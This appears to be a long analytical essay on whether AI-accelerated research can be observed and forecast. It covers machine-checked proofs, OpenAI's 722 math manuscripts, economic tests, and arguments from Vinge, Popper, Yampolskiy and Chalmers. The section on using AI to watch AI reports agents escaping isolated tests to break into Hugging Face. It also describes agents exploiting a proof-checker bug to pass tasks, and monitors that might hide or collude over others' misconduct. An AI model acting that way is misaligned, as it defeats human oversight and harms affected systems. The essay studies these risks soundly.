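Mathematicians can check some proofs in a similar way. When a proof is written in Lean, a programming language for proofs, a computer checks that each step follows from definitions, axioms and earlier steps under fixed rules. The check works whether a person or an AI wrote the proof, and even if nobody understands its main idea.

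Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means what its title claims. Suppose an AI proves that every number with a certain property is even, but because of a mistake in the definition, no number has that property. Lean would correctly accept the proof, and the theorem would be true but worthless. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* makes the same distinction between what a machine-checked proof guarantees and what a human reader must still check. Reading the statement and definitions is usually far less work than reading the proof, though it requires some understanding of the subject.

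Outside mathematics, people can try a device or compare a prediction with the result. If an AI correctly predicted the results of 90 out of 100 experiments and the best human theory predicted only 60, people would have good evidence that the AI had found something they had missed, even if they couldn't follow its reasoning. But these checks cover only what people test. A drug can work in a one-year trial and cause harm after ten years. Advice about which research to pursue or how to govern a country is even harder to check, because nobody can see what would have happened otherwise.

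### 722 manuscripts at once

OpenAI provided a large practical example on 6 October 2026, when it announced results from the unreleased model behind its Navier–Stokes claim in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The release contains 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and each result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing on average. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that nearly every result came from a single agent answering a single prompt.

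Some of the claimed results concern famous problems. One manuscript reportedly shows that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros in a region where mathematicians had been unable to rule them out, which would be a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. Another reportedly settles a question about operator algebras that has been open since the 1940s.

OpenAI said it had expanded these evaluations because the model had saturated its existing mathematics benchmarks. Open problems are a natural replacement because they are hard for everyone, but they have no answer key. OpenAI released Lean versions of many of the proofs, which anyone with a suitable computer can recheck. It acknowledged that some of the proofs without Lean versions might contain errors, and promised to publish corrected versions while keeping the old ones public.

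As of 7 October, nobody had independently verified the claims, according to The Free Press Journal. Experts usually take months or years to review a major result, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Chip.pl's *OpenAI ma model, którego nie udostępnia. Rozpracował setki zagadnień z matematyki* (2026) warns that checking the results may take far longer than generating them. If each manuscript took a 40-hour week to read, one mathematician would need about 15 years to read all 722. A hundred mathematicians could finish in less than two months, but only a few people may be qualified to judge some of the papers.

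AI-written proofs are also unusually hard to referee. In Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, the mathematician Daniel Litt complains that models overstate results from the literature or bury a crucial mistake in a tedious calculation. Mohammed Abouzaid of Stanford works on First Proof, a project that tests AI on research mathematics. He says its first round showed how difficult AI-written proofs can be to check. The team plans to pay anonymous reviewers for the second round.

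OpenAI had avoided part of this problem in August. For *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, its model wrote a Lean proof of every result, and finding all ten solutions would have cost only about $2,000 at its customer prices. But Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reports that some mathematicians objected to the work's academic rigour. A machine check can show that a theorem is true, but not whether the paper properly credits earlier work.

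Mathematicians also can't tell from the October release how reliable the model is. OpenAI chose which results to publish, and one family can cover several problems, so dividing the 372 families by the 4,000 problems (about 9%) doesn't give a success rate. According to International Business Times, OpenAI didn't disclose the model's name or the prompts, although OpenAI's own advisory group of mathematicians had asked AI companies to publish such details. Without them, outsiders can check the results but can't repeat the process that produced them.

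Forecasters need much less than a full review. If mathematicians chose 50 manuscripts at random and found 45 correct, the share of correct manuscripts in the release would probably be between 78% and 97%. That would be enough to show a large advance in AI's mathematical ability. The machine-checked proofs could show this sooner, once specialists had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

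Understanding the results will take longer. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026) reports that the advisory group described the release as the start of a process, since people still need time to understand the work and connect it to existing mathematics. In The Washington Post's *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* (2026), Rodrigo Ochigame, a historian of computing, says mathematicians might come to spend more time on understanding and on judging which ideas matter. Chiang's scientists do something similar, but mathematicians have a considerable advantage because the AI's papers are at least in the language of human mathematics.

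### Progress that needs the physical world

AI systems doing research could think much faster than people without being much faster at everything else. Genewein and colleagues point out that these systems would still have to run experiments and wait for the results, and that there is a limit to how fast factories can make better chips. Chemical reactions and moving heavy objects take time, and nobody can simulate new organisms or long-range weather precisely enough to make observation unnecessary.

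Suppose it takes a year to find a better battery material, a year to test how long it lasts and two years to build a factory. If AI cuts the search to a day, the first batteries still take three years to arrive. Customers then have to adopt them before they make much difference to the economy. These delays give people time to observe the technologies that AI produces, and each stage leaves evidence, such as test results, equipment orders and building sites.

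Software progress could leave almost no physical evidence. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that keeping up Moore's law takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. Companies and universities needed decades to train those people. A company with capable AI researchers could run about twenty times as many of them within hours by reassigning chips from other work, with no visible change to its data centres.

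A sudden wave of successful new machines and medicines would strongly suggest that research had sped up, but their absence six months after an intelligence explosion began would be very weak evidence against it, because few could have reached the market by then. If an AI company also wanted more chips, people might notice the change from new construction after a year or more.

### Nordhaus's economic tests

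The economist William Nordhaus looked for signs of runaway growth in economic statistics. Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, asked whether information technology was about to make growth increase sharply. In his account, the answer depends mainly on how easily information can substitute for other inputs to the economy. A standard equation for an economy of this kind is

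Y = [a·(A·K)^ρ + (1−a)·L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

where Y is output, K is capital such as machines and software, L is labour, A is how productive capital is, and a sets the relative importance of capital. The exponent ρ shows how easily capital can replace labour. Economists usually describe this with the elasticity of substitution, which is 1/(1−ρ). If the elasticity is above 1, capital can do a growing share of the work without limit.

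In Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model*, Robin Hanson describes a typical simulation in which Nordhaus held labour constant, let A grow by 10% a year and set the elasticity at 1.25, which makes ρ equal to 0.2. Economic growth accelerates even though innovation never speeds up. Eventually capital produces almost everything, and people invest part of the output in more capital. Because each unit of capital also keeps becoming more productive, the growth rate rises. This "singularity" is a period of very rapid growth in which output stays finite at every date.

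The model makes six predictions about which way economic statistics should move. Hanson reports that Nordhaus's best estimates had the wrong sign for four of them. The forum post *Are we approaching the singularity?* gives two of the tests: productivity growth should accelerate, though it had been slowing, and capital's share of income should rise towards 100%. Nordhaus concluded that a singularity would not come before 2100.

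The tests are useful for checking claims that the whole economy is already taking off, but much less useful as an early warning. In the equation above, if capital starts with a third of income and A·K grows by 10% a year, capital's share reaches only about 38% after ten years. Many other things could cause a rise of that size, including changes in taxes or in the power of large companies.

A rapid acceleration in AI progress inside AI companies might not show up in economic output at first. Suppose AI research accounted for 0.1% of output and became ten times as productive. Even if statisticians counted the full gain, total output would rise by less than 1%. It would rise much more once other industries used the resulting systems, but by then the software might have been improving rapidly for a year or more.

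The results are also dated, because Nordhaus's published version (2021) appeared before AI could do a meaningful share of AI research. Repeating the tests with data from 2026 would show whether AI had begun to transform the economy, but could not rule out an acceleration still confined to a few companies.

### Using AI to watch AI

If people can't read everything that AI systems produce, they can ask other AI systems to help, as investigators already have. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents that were supposed to be taking isolated cybersecurity tests got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Infocom reports that the operation was so extensive that the independent researchers who examined it needed AI to analyse it. Dawn Song, a vice-president of AI research at Meta, argues that people can no longer monitor AI agents adequately without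 AI tools.

AI can read a million messages and pick out the hundred that a person should see. It can also translate an informal proof into Lean, summarise an unfamiliar field or look for patterns in a company's research records. This help saves the most time in areas where fast progress leaves people little time to spare. *From AGI to ASI* begins by encouraging human readers to ask an AI assistant for a summary.

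But people then have to decide whether to trust the assistant. They don't need to trust an AI that writes a proof in Lean, because a separate program checks the proof, but there is no such check for a summary of a million messages. The assistant might miss something important, misunderstand it or, if it had reasons to protect the other agents, deliberately leave it out.

Investigators can test the assistant by reading a random sample of the messages themselves. If they read 100 messages that it had marked as harmless and found nothing wrong, they could be fairly confident that it had misclassified fewer than 3% of such messages. That would be good evidence against a common problem, but not against a plan contained in three messages out of a million. They could also hide known problems among the messages and count how many the assistant found. This would measure how well it finds problems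 that people can think of and recognise, but it might perform differently on others.

A second AI assistant helps most when its mistakes differ from the first one's. If each misses 5% of problems and their mistakes are independent, together they miss only 0.25%. But if the same company trained both in the same way, they might miss nearly the same 5%.

Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers asked a group of AI agents to prove increasingly difficult mathematical conjectures as part of a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the automated proof checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly through the group. But some agents pointed out the cheating, tried to alert the conference's organisers and eventually staged a boycott. The researchers thought the cheating could have been contained if those agents had been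 able to call in a human or sanction the others.

The experiment shows that even a formal checker is only as reliable as the software around it, and that agents searching hard for a solution may find flaws in that software before people do. It also shows that AI agents can report misconduct without being asked to look for it. They may not always do so, since agents might also persuade one another to stay silent. AI monitors are therefore most useful when they produce evidence that people or simple programs can check, such as the exact step where a proof fails.

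### Is "unobservable" the right word?

People could still observe progress after AI fully automates research, so "unobservable" is too strong a word for it. Faster research would not stop them from running a proof checker, trying a new device or seeing which of two systems wins a game. If nobody could follow how the most capable systems reach their conclusions, "unobservable" would be a fair description of that reasoning, but "not understood" would be more accurate, because people could still observe the conclusions and test many of them.

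For forecasters, the more serious problem is usually that evidence arrives late. They can estimate how fast AI is improving without understanding the proofs it writes, but even a reliable estimate is little use for preparation if it arrives after the change. The evidence will also be partial, because people will have much better evidence about mathematics and programming than about judgement, and about released systems than about secret ones.

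An acceleration would be hardest to observe if it were short and happened inside one company that released nothing until it was over. If it lasted two months, the public might see no sign of it during that time. Some of the company's staff would still see it, at least through test scores and computing records, so evidence would exist that outsiders didn't have.

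## Is there a point beyond which prediction is impossible?

People could still measure and test AI systems that are better than people at research. Some writers make the more radical claim that once AI becomes more intelligent than people, no evidence will let anyone predict what happens next. They have defended it by comparing people with animals, analysing what a discovery is, and applying theorems about computer programs. These arguments establish limits on prediction, but none identifies a date after which people can predict nothing.

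### A wall across the future

The best-known version is in Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He told a NASA symposium that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He based these dates largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. AI was the most obvious route, but he thought computer networks, closer links between people and machines, or changes to human biology might also produce a superhuman mind.

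Vernor Vinge called the arrival of superhuman intelligence a singularity, "a point where our models must be discarded". Nothing becomes infinite at this point, unlike at the singularity in an equation for hyperbolic growth. Vinge knew the problem as a novelist. Writers of "hard" science fiction try to work out in detail what technology might do, and more and more of them felt "an opaque wall across the future". They had once been able to set galactic empires millions of years ahead, but now even an empire of a few planets seemed to belong to a time after superhuman intelligence. An author can give a character a faster spaceship without knowing how to build one, but can't write out a plan cleverer than any the author can think of.

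Vinge supported the claim with a comparison to evolution. Animals often adapt to new problems no faster than natural selection allows. People can imagine the results of an action before trying it, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. If machines could simulate results much faster still, he expected a world as different from the human past as people are from the lower animals. He admitted that he could describe what would follow only by analogy.

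How far the analogies apply depends on the kind of mind people create. Vinge called a mind that thinks like a person, only much faster, weakly superhuman. If it were a million times faster, a thought that took it one second would take a person about twelve days. Nobody could predict its decisions in time, but a patient person could follow any one of them afterwards. A strongly superhuman mind would differ in kind. Vinge asked whether a dog's mind, running at very high speed for the equivalent of a thousand years, would ever reach a human insight. He plainly doubted it, and thought a similar gap might separate people from strongly superhuman minds.

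People trying to predict superhuman machines may not be much like dogs trying to predict people. Unlike dogs, people have language, so they can write down theories about minds unlike their own, check them with computers and teach them to one another. Superhuman machines might therefore differ from people mostly in speed and memory, though nobody has evidence that settles this. Even dogs can predict some of what people do. A dog can learn that a walk follows when its owner picks up the lead, without knowing why people go for walks.

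Vinge later put his claim more mildly. In September 1998 the economist Robin Hanson ran an online discussion of the essay and posted Vinge's own summary, in which Vinge wrote that superhuman intelligence would produce progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past" (Hanson 1998, *Singularity*). Vinge kept using the word "unknowable", but Hanson was mostly satisfied that he did not mean it literally. Vinge (1998) still thought the change would very likely be as large as the difference between a chimpanzee, or even a goldfish, and a person. He preferred "singularity" to "horizon" partly because "horizon" suggested earlier technological changes, which flexible human minds could cope with.

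Vinge's original essay also fits the milder claim better. He predicted that strongly superhuman minds would probably communicate far faster than speech or writing allows. He also urged people to use their freedom to set the initial conditions, which would be pointless if they could predict nothing about the results.

### Three ideas with one name

By 2007, people were using "the singularity" for several different ideas. That year, Eliezer Yudkowsky distinguished three schools of thought in an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation he co-founded. He separated each school's core claim from a stronger claim that some of its supporters make.

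| School | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology helps people develop more technology, so change speeds up | Progress follows smooth curves, so forecasters can date new technologies fairly precisely |
| Event horizon | Minds smarter than people will make the future stranger than most science fiction | The future after such minds exist is absolutely unpredictable |
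| Intelligence explosion | Smarter minds can make themselves smarter still | Each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, until the process reaches physical limits |

The strong claims conflict, even though the core claims support one another. If someone extended Moore's law to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, supporters of a strict event horizon would say that no one can forecast beyond that arrival. Supporters of an intelligence explosion would also reject the forecast, because they expect progress to become much faster once machines do the inventing.

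Yudkowsky names Vinge as the advocate of the event horizon, but Vinge's essay draws on all three schools. Vinge used hardware trends to predict when superhuman intelligence would arrive, and he expected it to start a runaway process. This was consistent with an event horizon because he applied the trends only to the years before the singularity. The period in which he expected superhuman intelligence has about four years left, and it includes 2027, the AI Futures Project's latest date for a superhuman AI researcher.

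### Popper on future knowledge

The philosopher Karl Popper had already argued that nobody can predict the course of history, with or without superhuman machines. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) he was attacking theories, such as Marxism, that claim to have found laws of historical development. The blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?* sets out the argument from his preface:

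1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge.
3. Nobody can therefore predict the future course of history.
4. No scientific theory of historical development can therefore serve as a basis for predicting history.
5. The basic aim of historicism is therefore mistaken, and historicism collapses.

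The argument depends on step 2, which Popper supported by writing that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". For example, if someone in 1957 had clearly understood how the internet would work, that knowledge would already have existed in 1957 and would not have been a future discovery. Popper accepted that this short argument was not a proof. He later published a longer argument, meant to show that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can use scientific methods to predict its own future results.

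Critics object that the short argument is true only by definition. Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* compares it to a professor telling students that they won't know some of the answers in an exam, because nobody can know the answer to a question they don't know the answer to. This doesn't show that the exam contains any such questions. Likewise, Popper's definition of future knowledge can't show that people will discover anything unexpected. Past experience makes such discoveries very likely, but then the argument relies on historical evidence as well as logic. Lagerspetz (2004), in *Predictability and the growth of knowledge*, defends Popper against some of his critics but concludes that the argument itself rests on a weak form of historicism.

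Even if the argument is sound, it shows only that people can't know the content of a discovery in advance. People in the early twentieth century predicted television without knowing how to make a television set. Forecasters can also estimate the rate of progress. Farmer and Lafond's method gives a likely price for solar modules in 2030 without describing any of the inventions that will make them cheaper. Established science also sets limits, so an engineer can be confident that no future engine will get more energy out of its fuel than the fuel contains.

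Popper himself accepted conditional predictions, which state what will follow if something else happens. For example, much encryption relies on the difficulty of finding the prime factors of very large numbers. Even without knowing a fast way to find them, we can predict that anyone who discovered one could read many secret messages.

Popper's argument doesn't depend on superhuman intelligence, so it applied in 1957 as much as it would after an intelligence explosion. Faster research would put more unknown discoveries into a given period. If AI fitted ten years of discoveries into one, a forecaster looking one year ahead would face about as many unknown discoveries as one looking ten years ahead does at the ordinary pace. Forecasts would become unreliable sooner, but there would be no particular date when they became impossible.

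The argument also depends on whose knowledge it refers to. At the start of October 2026, OpenAI had hundreds of mathematical results that the public had not seen. Those results were future knowledge for outsiders, but OpenAI's staff could have described the coming announcement in detail.

### Predicting a mind smarter than one's own

A separate argument is based on the difference in intelligence between humans and a superintelligence. Its simplest form, given in the event horizon entry on the online forum LessWrong, is that anyone who could always predict what a superintelligence would do would also be a superintelligence.

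In *Unpredictability of AI*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2019) defines unpredictability as people's inability to predict "precisely and consistently" which actions an intelligent system will take to achieve its goals, even if they know the goals. He then gives a proof by contradiction that a superintelligence would be unpredictable in this sense. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would therefore be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so no person could accurately predict its decisions.

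At most, this proves that people will predict some of the decisions incorrectly. Anyone can still predict that a superintelligence trying to give the correct answer to 17 × 24 will say 408, or that a chess champion with only one legal move will play it.

The step from predicting a system's decisions to being as smart as the system is also doubtful, because people can use tools. If a chess program involves no randomness, someone who runs an exact copy on a faster computer can know its next move before the original plays it, without being any better at chess. A defender of the proof could reasonably reply that the person and the copy together are as smart as the original, but then the proof limits only what people can predict unaided.

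A program can be unpredictable even below human level. Yampolskiy quotes the reference site Arbital for the point that a program less competent than a person overall might still surprise people by searching options that humans find hard to explore.

Yampolskiy accepts that people can do better than chance, and suggests measuring how much better with "Bayesian surprise", the change in an observer's beliefs after seeing what the system does. Suppose a champion has 32 legal moves. An observer who gives each move a chance of 1 in 32 gains log₂ 32, or 5 bits, of information on seeing the move. An observer who had given the correct move a chance of 1 in 4 gains only 2 bits. The second observer may still guess wrong more often than right, but is three-fifths less surprised. Yampolskiy proposes, as a rough rule, that surprise increases in proportion to the difference in intelligence between observer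 and system. If so, predictions would get steadily worse as AI improved, with no sudden failure when it overtook people.

### What the halting problem rules out

One impossibility result from computer science doesn't rely on comparing intelligence. In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argue that no general method can determine whether a superintelligent program will harm people. The paper received wide press coverage when the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published it in 2021.

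Their argument uses the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. In the 1930s Alan Turing and Alonzo Church independently showed that no program can solve it in every case. Suppose that a program H could. A programmer could then write another program, D, which takes the text of any program and uses H to check whether that program would stop when given its own text. D then runs forever if H outputs "stops", and stops if H outputs "runs forever". When D is given its own text, it does the opposite of what H outputs, so H is wrong about D and no such H can exist.

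Alfonseca and colleagues show that a perfect detector of harm would solve the halting problem. For any program T that cannot affect the outside world, one can write a longer program that runs T and does something harmful if T ever stops. The longer program harms people exactly when T stops, so a perfect harm detector would reveal whether T stops. No algorithm can do that for every T, so no perfect harm detector exists. A related result, Rice's theorem, extends this to every non-trivial property of what programs do. The researchers infer that people might not know when a superintelligent machine had arrived.

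The abstract of the published version describes "total containment" as impossible in principle. The word "total" matters because the theorem shows only that no method can give the right answer for every possible program. It doesn't show that people will be unable to answer the question for a particular program. For example, we can tell that a program that prints a single word and then exits will stop.

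It can be very hard to prove whether a particular program will ever stop. Alfonseca and colleagues give the example of busy beavers, programs for an extremely simple computer that write as many symbols as possible before stopping. In 2016, about 40 programs with only five working states were still unresolved. Researchers believed that these programs ran forever but hadn't proved it. In 2024 an online collaboration settled the remaining cases and checked the proof by computer. No general method can determine whether any given program will stop, but the answer is now known for every five-state program.

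People can also choose to write software in a restricted form that they can verify, as engineers do for some train-scheduling systems. Alfonseca and colleagues reply that a superintelligence useful against epidemics or poverty would have to be far more general, and would take in information about the whole world. That is a serious practical difficulty, but the theorem doesn't show that it is insurmountable. They also define control very strictly, as allowing a program to run if and only if it is harmless. The theorem doesn't rule out a cautious checker that blocks every program it can't clear, though this would block many harmless programs too.

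The theorem applies only to computers with unlimited memory. A computer with fixed memory and no new input has a finite number of states, so if it never stops, it must eventually repeat one, and an observer could in principle detect the repetition. This is little help in practice, because 300 bits of memory already allow about 10⁹⁰ states, more than there are atoms in the visible universe. Large AI systems would therefore be difficult to predict even without Turing and Church's result.

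The University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk argues in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) that the theorem doesn't rule out practical work on making future AI safe. Alfonseca and colleagues themselves note that people use smartphones without any proof that an app won't start a nuclear war. They doubt that the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligence, partly because it is harder to make assumptions about machines that learn. They may well be right, but this is a reason to worry about learning systems in particular, whereas the theorem applies equally to smartphones.

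A process can also be unpredictable in detail but predictable on a larger scale. For some cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change according to simple rules, the only way to find out what every cell will do is to run them. Israeli and Goldenfeld, whose work Yampolskiy describes, built simpler automata that reproduced the large-scale behaviour of such systems without tracking the small details.

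### Predicting the winner but not the moves

Similarly, we may be unable to predict a more capable agent's actions but still able to predict something about their results. This is called Vingean uncertainty. Although it is named after Vinge, the idea is mainly a reply to his "opaque wall".

Chess provides the standard example. Suppose a club player rated 1,500 is watching a champion rated 2,800 play another club player rated 1,500. Counting a draw as half a win, the champion's expected score under the usual rating formula is

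1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where d is the difference in ratings. With a difference of 1,300 points, this comes to about 0.9994, so the spectator can be almost certain who will win. The champion's moves are much harder to predict. If the spectator guesses each one correctly 40% of the time, the chance of guessing 40 in a row is about one in eight quadrillion. Against a still stronger champion, the spectator would probably guess fewer moves correctly but could be even more certain of the result.

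A player who chose moves by rolling dice would also be hard to predict, but would lose almost every game. In a 2008 essay that Yampolskiy quotes, Yudkowsky describes intelligence as having a "weird balance between the unpredictability of actions and the predictability of outcomes".

To predict the winner, the spectator has to know both what the champion is trying to do and how skilled the players are relative to each other. A forecast based on accurate ratings will still fail if the champion is teaching a child and wants the child to win. The programmers of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, did not know which moves it would make, but they knew it would play to win. Knowing its goal was not enough to predict the result, since it lost a match to the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1996 and beat him in 1997.

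People may not know an AI system's goal so precisely. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, also quoted by Yampolskiy, suggest that people may be able to predict the consequences of running a smarter agent by inspecting its design. Anyone who builds a system smarter than themselves has to rely on something like this, since they approve the design without knowing exactly what the system will do. But if the designers are wrong about the goal, greater capability makes their forecast worse, because the system will be better at achieving something they did not intend. Some writers try to avoid this problem by deducing intermediate goals that almost any advanced agent would share, whatever its final goal.

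Relative skill is also harder to judge outside chess. Everyone knows the rules of chess, but in other areas an advanced agent might use facts that people haven't discovered. A tenth-century engineer who knew that a twentieth-century army wanted to capture a castle would still have badly overestimated how well its walls would protect it. Well-tested science reduces this problem in some areas. Yampolskiy cites the argument that even an arbitrarily smart agent shouldn't be able to turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents. Human psychology is much less well understood, so people have less basis for deciding what an agent could never persuade them to do.

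Even a correct forecast that a system will succeed covers only what its goal specifies. The chess spectator knows who will win but not how long the game will last or which pieces will be left at the end. This hardly matters in chess but could matter a great deal if a powerful system set out to cure a disease. Yampolskiy argues that most ways to reach any desirable state of the world are undesirable and unsafe. People could be confident that the system would find a cure and still have no idea what else it would do along the way.

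Outcomes also become less predictable when competitors are evenly matched. Two champions with the same rating each have an expected score of one half, and knowing that both want to win doesn't help a spectator predict the winner. The same would be true of several superhuman AI systems with similar abilities and conflicting goals. In a reply to Vinge that Yampolskiy reproduces, Bostrom suggested that economic reasoning might still predict some of their behaviour. For example, if several traders can move goods cheaply between two markets, prices in those markets will probably end up close together, whichever trader makes the most money.

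## Does an intelligence explosion follow from its premises?

Nobody has observed an intelligence explosion, so people who expect one have often argued for it by deduction. A deductive argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever all its premises are. Anyone who accepts that an argument is valid but doubts its conclusion must therefore doubt at least one premise. This helps when data are scarce, because it replaces a large, vague question with several narrower ones, and there may already be evidence about some of them. But an argument's validity doesn't make its premises more certain.

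### The arithmetic of premises

Suppose an argument has five premises and each is 90% likely to be true. If they are independent, the chance that all five are true is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. If they aren't, it could be anything from 50%, when no two are ever false together, to 90%, when they are always false together. The minimum is 50% because five separate 10% chances of failure add up to 50%. Someone who is 90% sure of each premise, but doesn't know how they are connected, can therefore conclude only that the chance of all five being true is at least 50%.

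The conclusion might also be true for a reason the argument doesn't mention, so it is at least as likely as all the premises being true together.

People can also make the opposite mistake of splitting a claim into so many steps that it looks far too unlikely. Twenty steps at 90% each give only 12%. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. In August 2015, Nate Silver gave Donald Trump about a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, because Trump would have to get through six stages with roughly a 50% chance at each. Trump's win doesn't by itself prove that the forecast was unreasonable. But a candidate who survives three stages is probably stronger than he first seemed, so his chance at the fourth should be higher than 50%.

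Each premise needs a probability that assumes all the earlier premises are true. If those probabilities were 90%, 95%, 97%, 98% and 99% for the five premises, their product would be 80% instead of 59%. Forecasters can also estimate the conclusion directly and investigate if the two answers are far apart.

### Good's argument

In a paper written in 1965, Good (1966) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. His earlier version of the argument, in *Speculations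 on perceptrons and other automata* (Good, 1959), required only a machine "good enough" to be put to work designing a better one.

In a passage that Vinge quotes, Good also wrote that someone would more likely than not build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. That forecast was wrong, but his deduction doesn't depend on it, because the deduction is about what would happen if such a machine existed.

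The first step of the deduction follows almost by definition. If people designed a machine that is better at designing machines than they are, it should be able to improve on their best work, including itself. This assumes only that a better machine is possible.

However, a series of improvements doesn't have to become an explosion. Suppose the first machine is 10% more intelligent than its designers, the next is 5% more intelligent than the first, the next 2.5%, and so on. Every machine is better than the one that designed it, and the series never ends, but no machine is more than about 21% more intelligent than the original designers. Good's argument needed a further premise about the size of the improvements, which he did not state.

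### Chalmers's reconstruction

The philosopher David Chalmers supplied the missing premise. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, divided the argument into three premises:

- Equivalence: before long, there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average person.
- Extension: soon after that, there will be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent person.
- Amplification: soon after that, there will be superintelligence, at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse.

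Chalmers used "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, so someone could accept every premise and still have no opinion about 2027. He thought human-level AI was more likely than not before 2100, but said he would be surprised to see it within 30 years.

Each premise also includes the words "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. Chalmers lists disasters, unwillingness and active prevention, and treats shortages of resources such as energy or money as a similar obstacle. He does not define a defeater as anything that would prevent a singularity, because the conclusion would then be almost trivially true.

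He supports equivalence with two arguments. If the brain is a machine, people should eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce human behaviour. And if evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, people who can plan ahead should be able to do it much faster. Both arguments are better evidence that human-level AI is possible than that it will arrive by any particular date.

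The case for extension depends on how people create the AI. Chalmers calls a method extendible if developers can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Having children creates human-level intelligence but isn't extendible, because parents can't easily improve the process to produce more intelligent children. Similarly, a more accurate brain simulation wouldn't be much more intelligent. Machine learning probably is extendible, because developers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer.

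Chalmers's argument for amplification relies on what he calls the proportionality thesis: an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, intelligence increases a hundredfold within 49 generations. The table separates the parts of his argument that are true by definition from those that need evidence.

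| Premise | True by definition | Needs evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | A system that behaves like a person in every relevant way counts as human-level AI | People can build one |
| Extension | Improving an extendible method produces more intelligent AI | Developers will reach human-level AI by an extendible method, or soon find one afterwards |
| Amplification | Without defeaters, each system creates the successors it is able to create | Design ability rises at least in proportion to intelligence, for enough generations |

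Recent experience supports extension fairly well. Developers built today's leading systems with machine learning, and have been improving the method in small steps since before GPT-2. Progress is less certain to continue until systems surpass the best people in every kind of research, because developers have made the most progress on tasks that a computer can grade.

The proportionality thesis is the weakest part of the argument. Suppose someone gives equivalence a 95% chance, extension a 95% chance if equivalence is true, and amplification a 50% chance if both are true. The chance that all three are true is then about 45%, and becoming certain of equivalence and extension would raise it only to 50%. Almost all the useful disagreement is therefore about amplification.

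The thesis also depends on how intelligence is measured. If four generations of machines score 1, 2, 4 and 8, each is twice as intelligent as the last. On a logarithmic scale, the same machines might score 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the percentage improvement would shrink with each generation. Chalmers accepts this and says the argument is interesting only for measures that fit ordinary ideas of intelligence reasonably well.

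He also shows that the argument doesn't require intelligence to be a single quantity. It requires one ability that can be used to improve itself. Programming is an example if better programmers can build systems that are better still at programming. The argument also requires a link between that ability and others that people care about, such as science or warfare. If the link is weak, programming ability could explode while scientific judgement hardly changed. OpenAI's agents give some reason to take this possibility seriously, since they are much better at monitoring training runs than at several other parts of research.

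Chalmers considers a lack of motivation the most likely thing to prevent an intelligence explosion. People might decide not to build more capable AI systems, or the systems might decide that creating successors was against their own interests. A single system that strongly valued creating a more capable successor might be enough to restart the process, unless other advanced systems already existed and could restrain it. The AI Futures Project's latest forecasts also depend on motivation, because their 2027 dates apply only if developers don't deliberately slow down.

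### Thorstad's objections

*Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) is the most detailed philosophical criticism of the argument. David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, accepts for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a meaningful idea and that AI may come close to human level. He therefore focuses on amplification rather than equivalence.

Thorstad's most direct objection is that Chalmers has very little evidence for the proportionality thesis. Chalmers points out that the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person was fairly small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that this is one example from the earliest days of computing, when easy discoveries were still available, so it can't show that growth would continue through many generations. The example also mixes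 up intelligence with design ability, since some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but could not have designed a computer.

Chalmers could avoid the second problem by replacing intelligence with design ability throughout. Thorstad answers that it isn't obvious that Turing's machines could design anything, or that the difference between Turing and an average person was small. His answer was strong when the only evidence came from Turing's time, but researchers can now measure how much a better model speeds up the design of its successors. On Cunningham and colleagues' main figures, the effect was too weak on average to sustain itself between early 2025 and mid-2026, though it seemed to be getting stronger. This is mild evidence against proportionality so far, and weak evidence about later systems.

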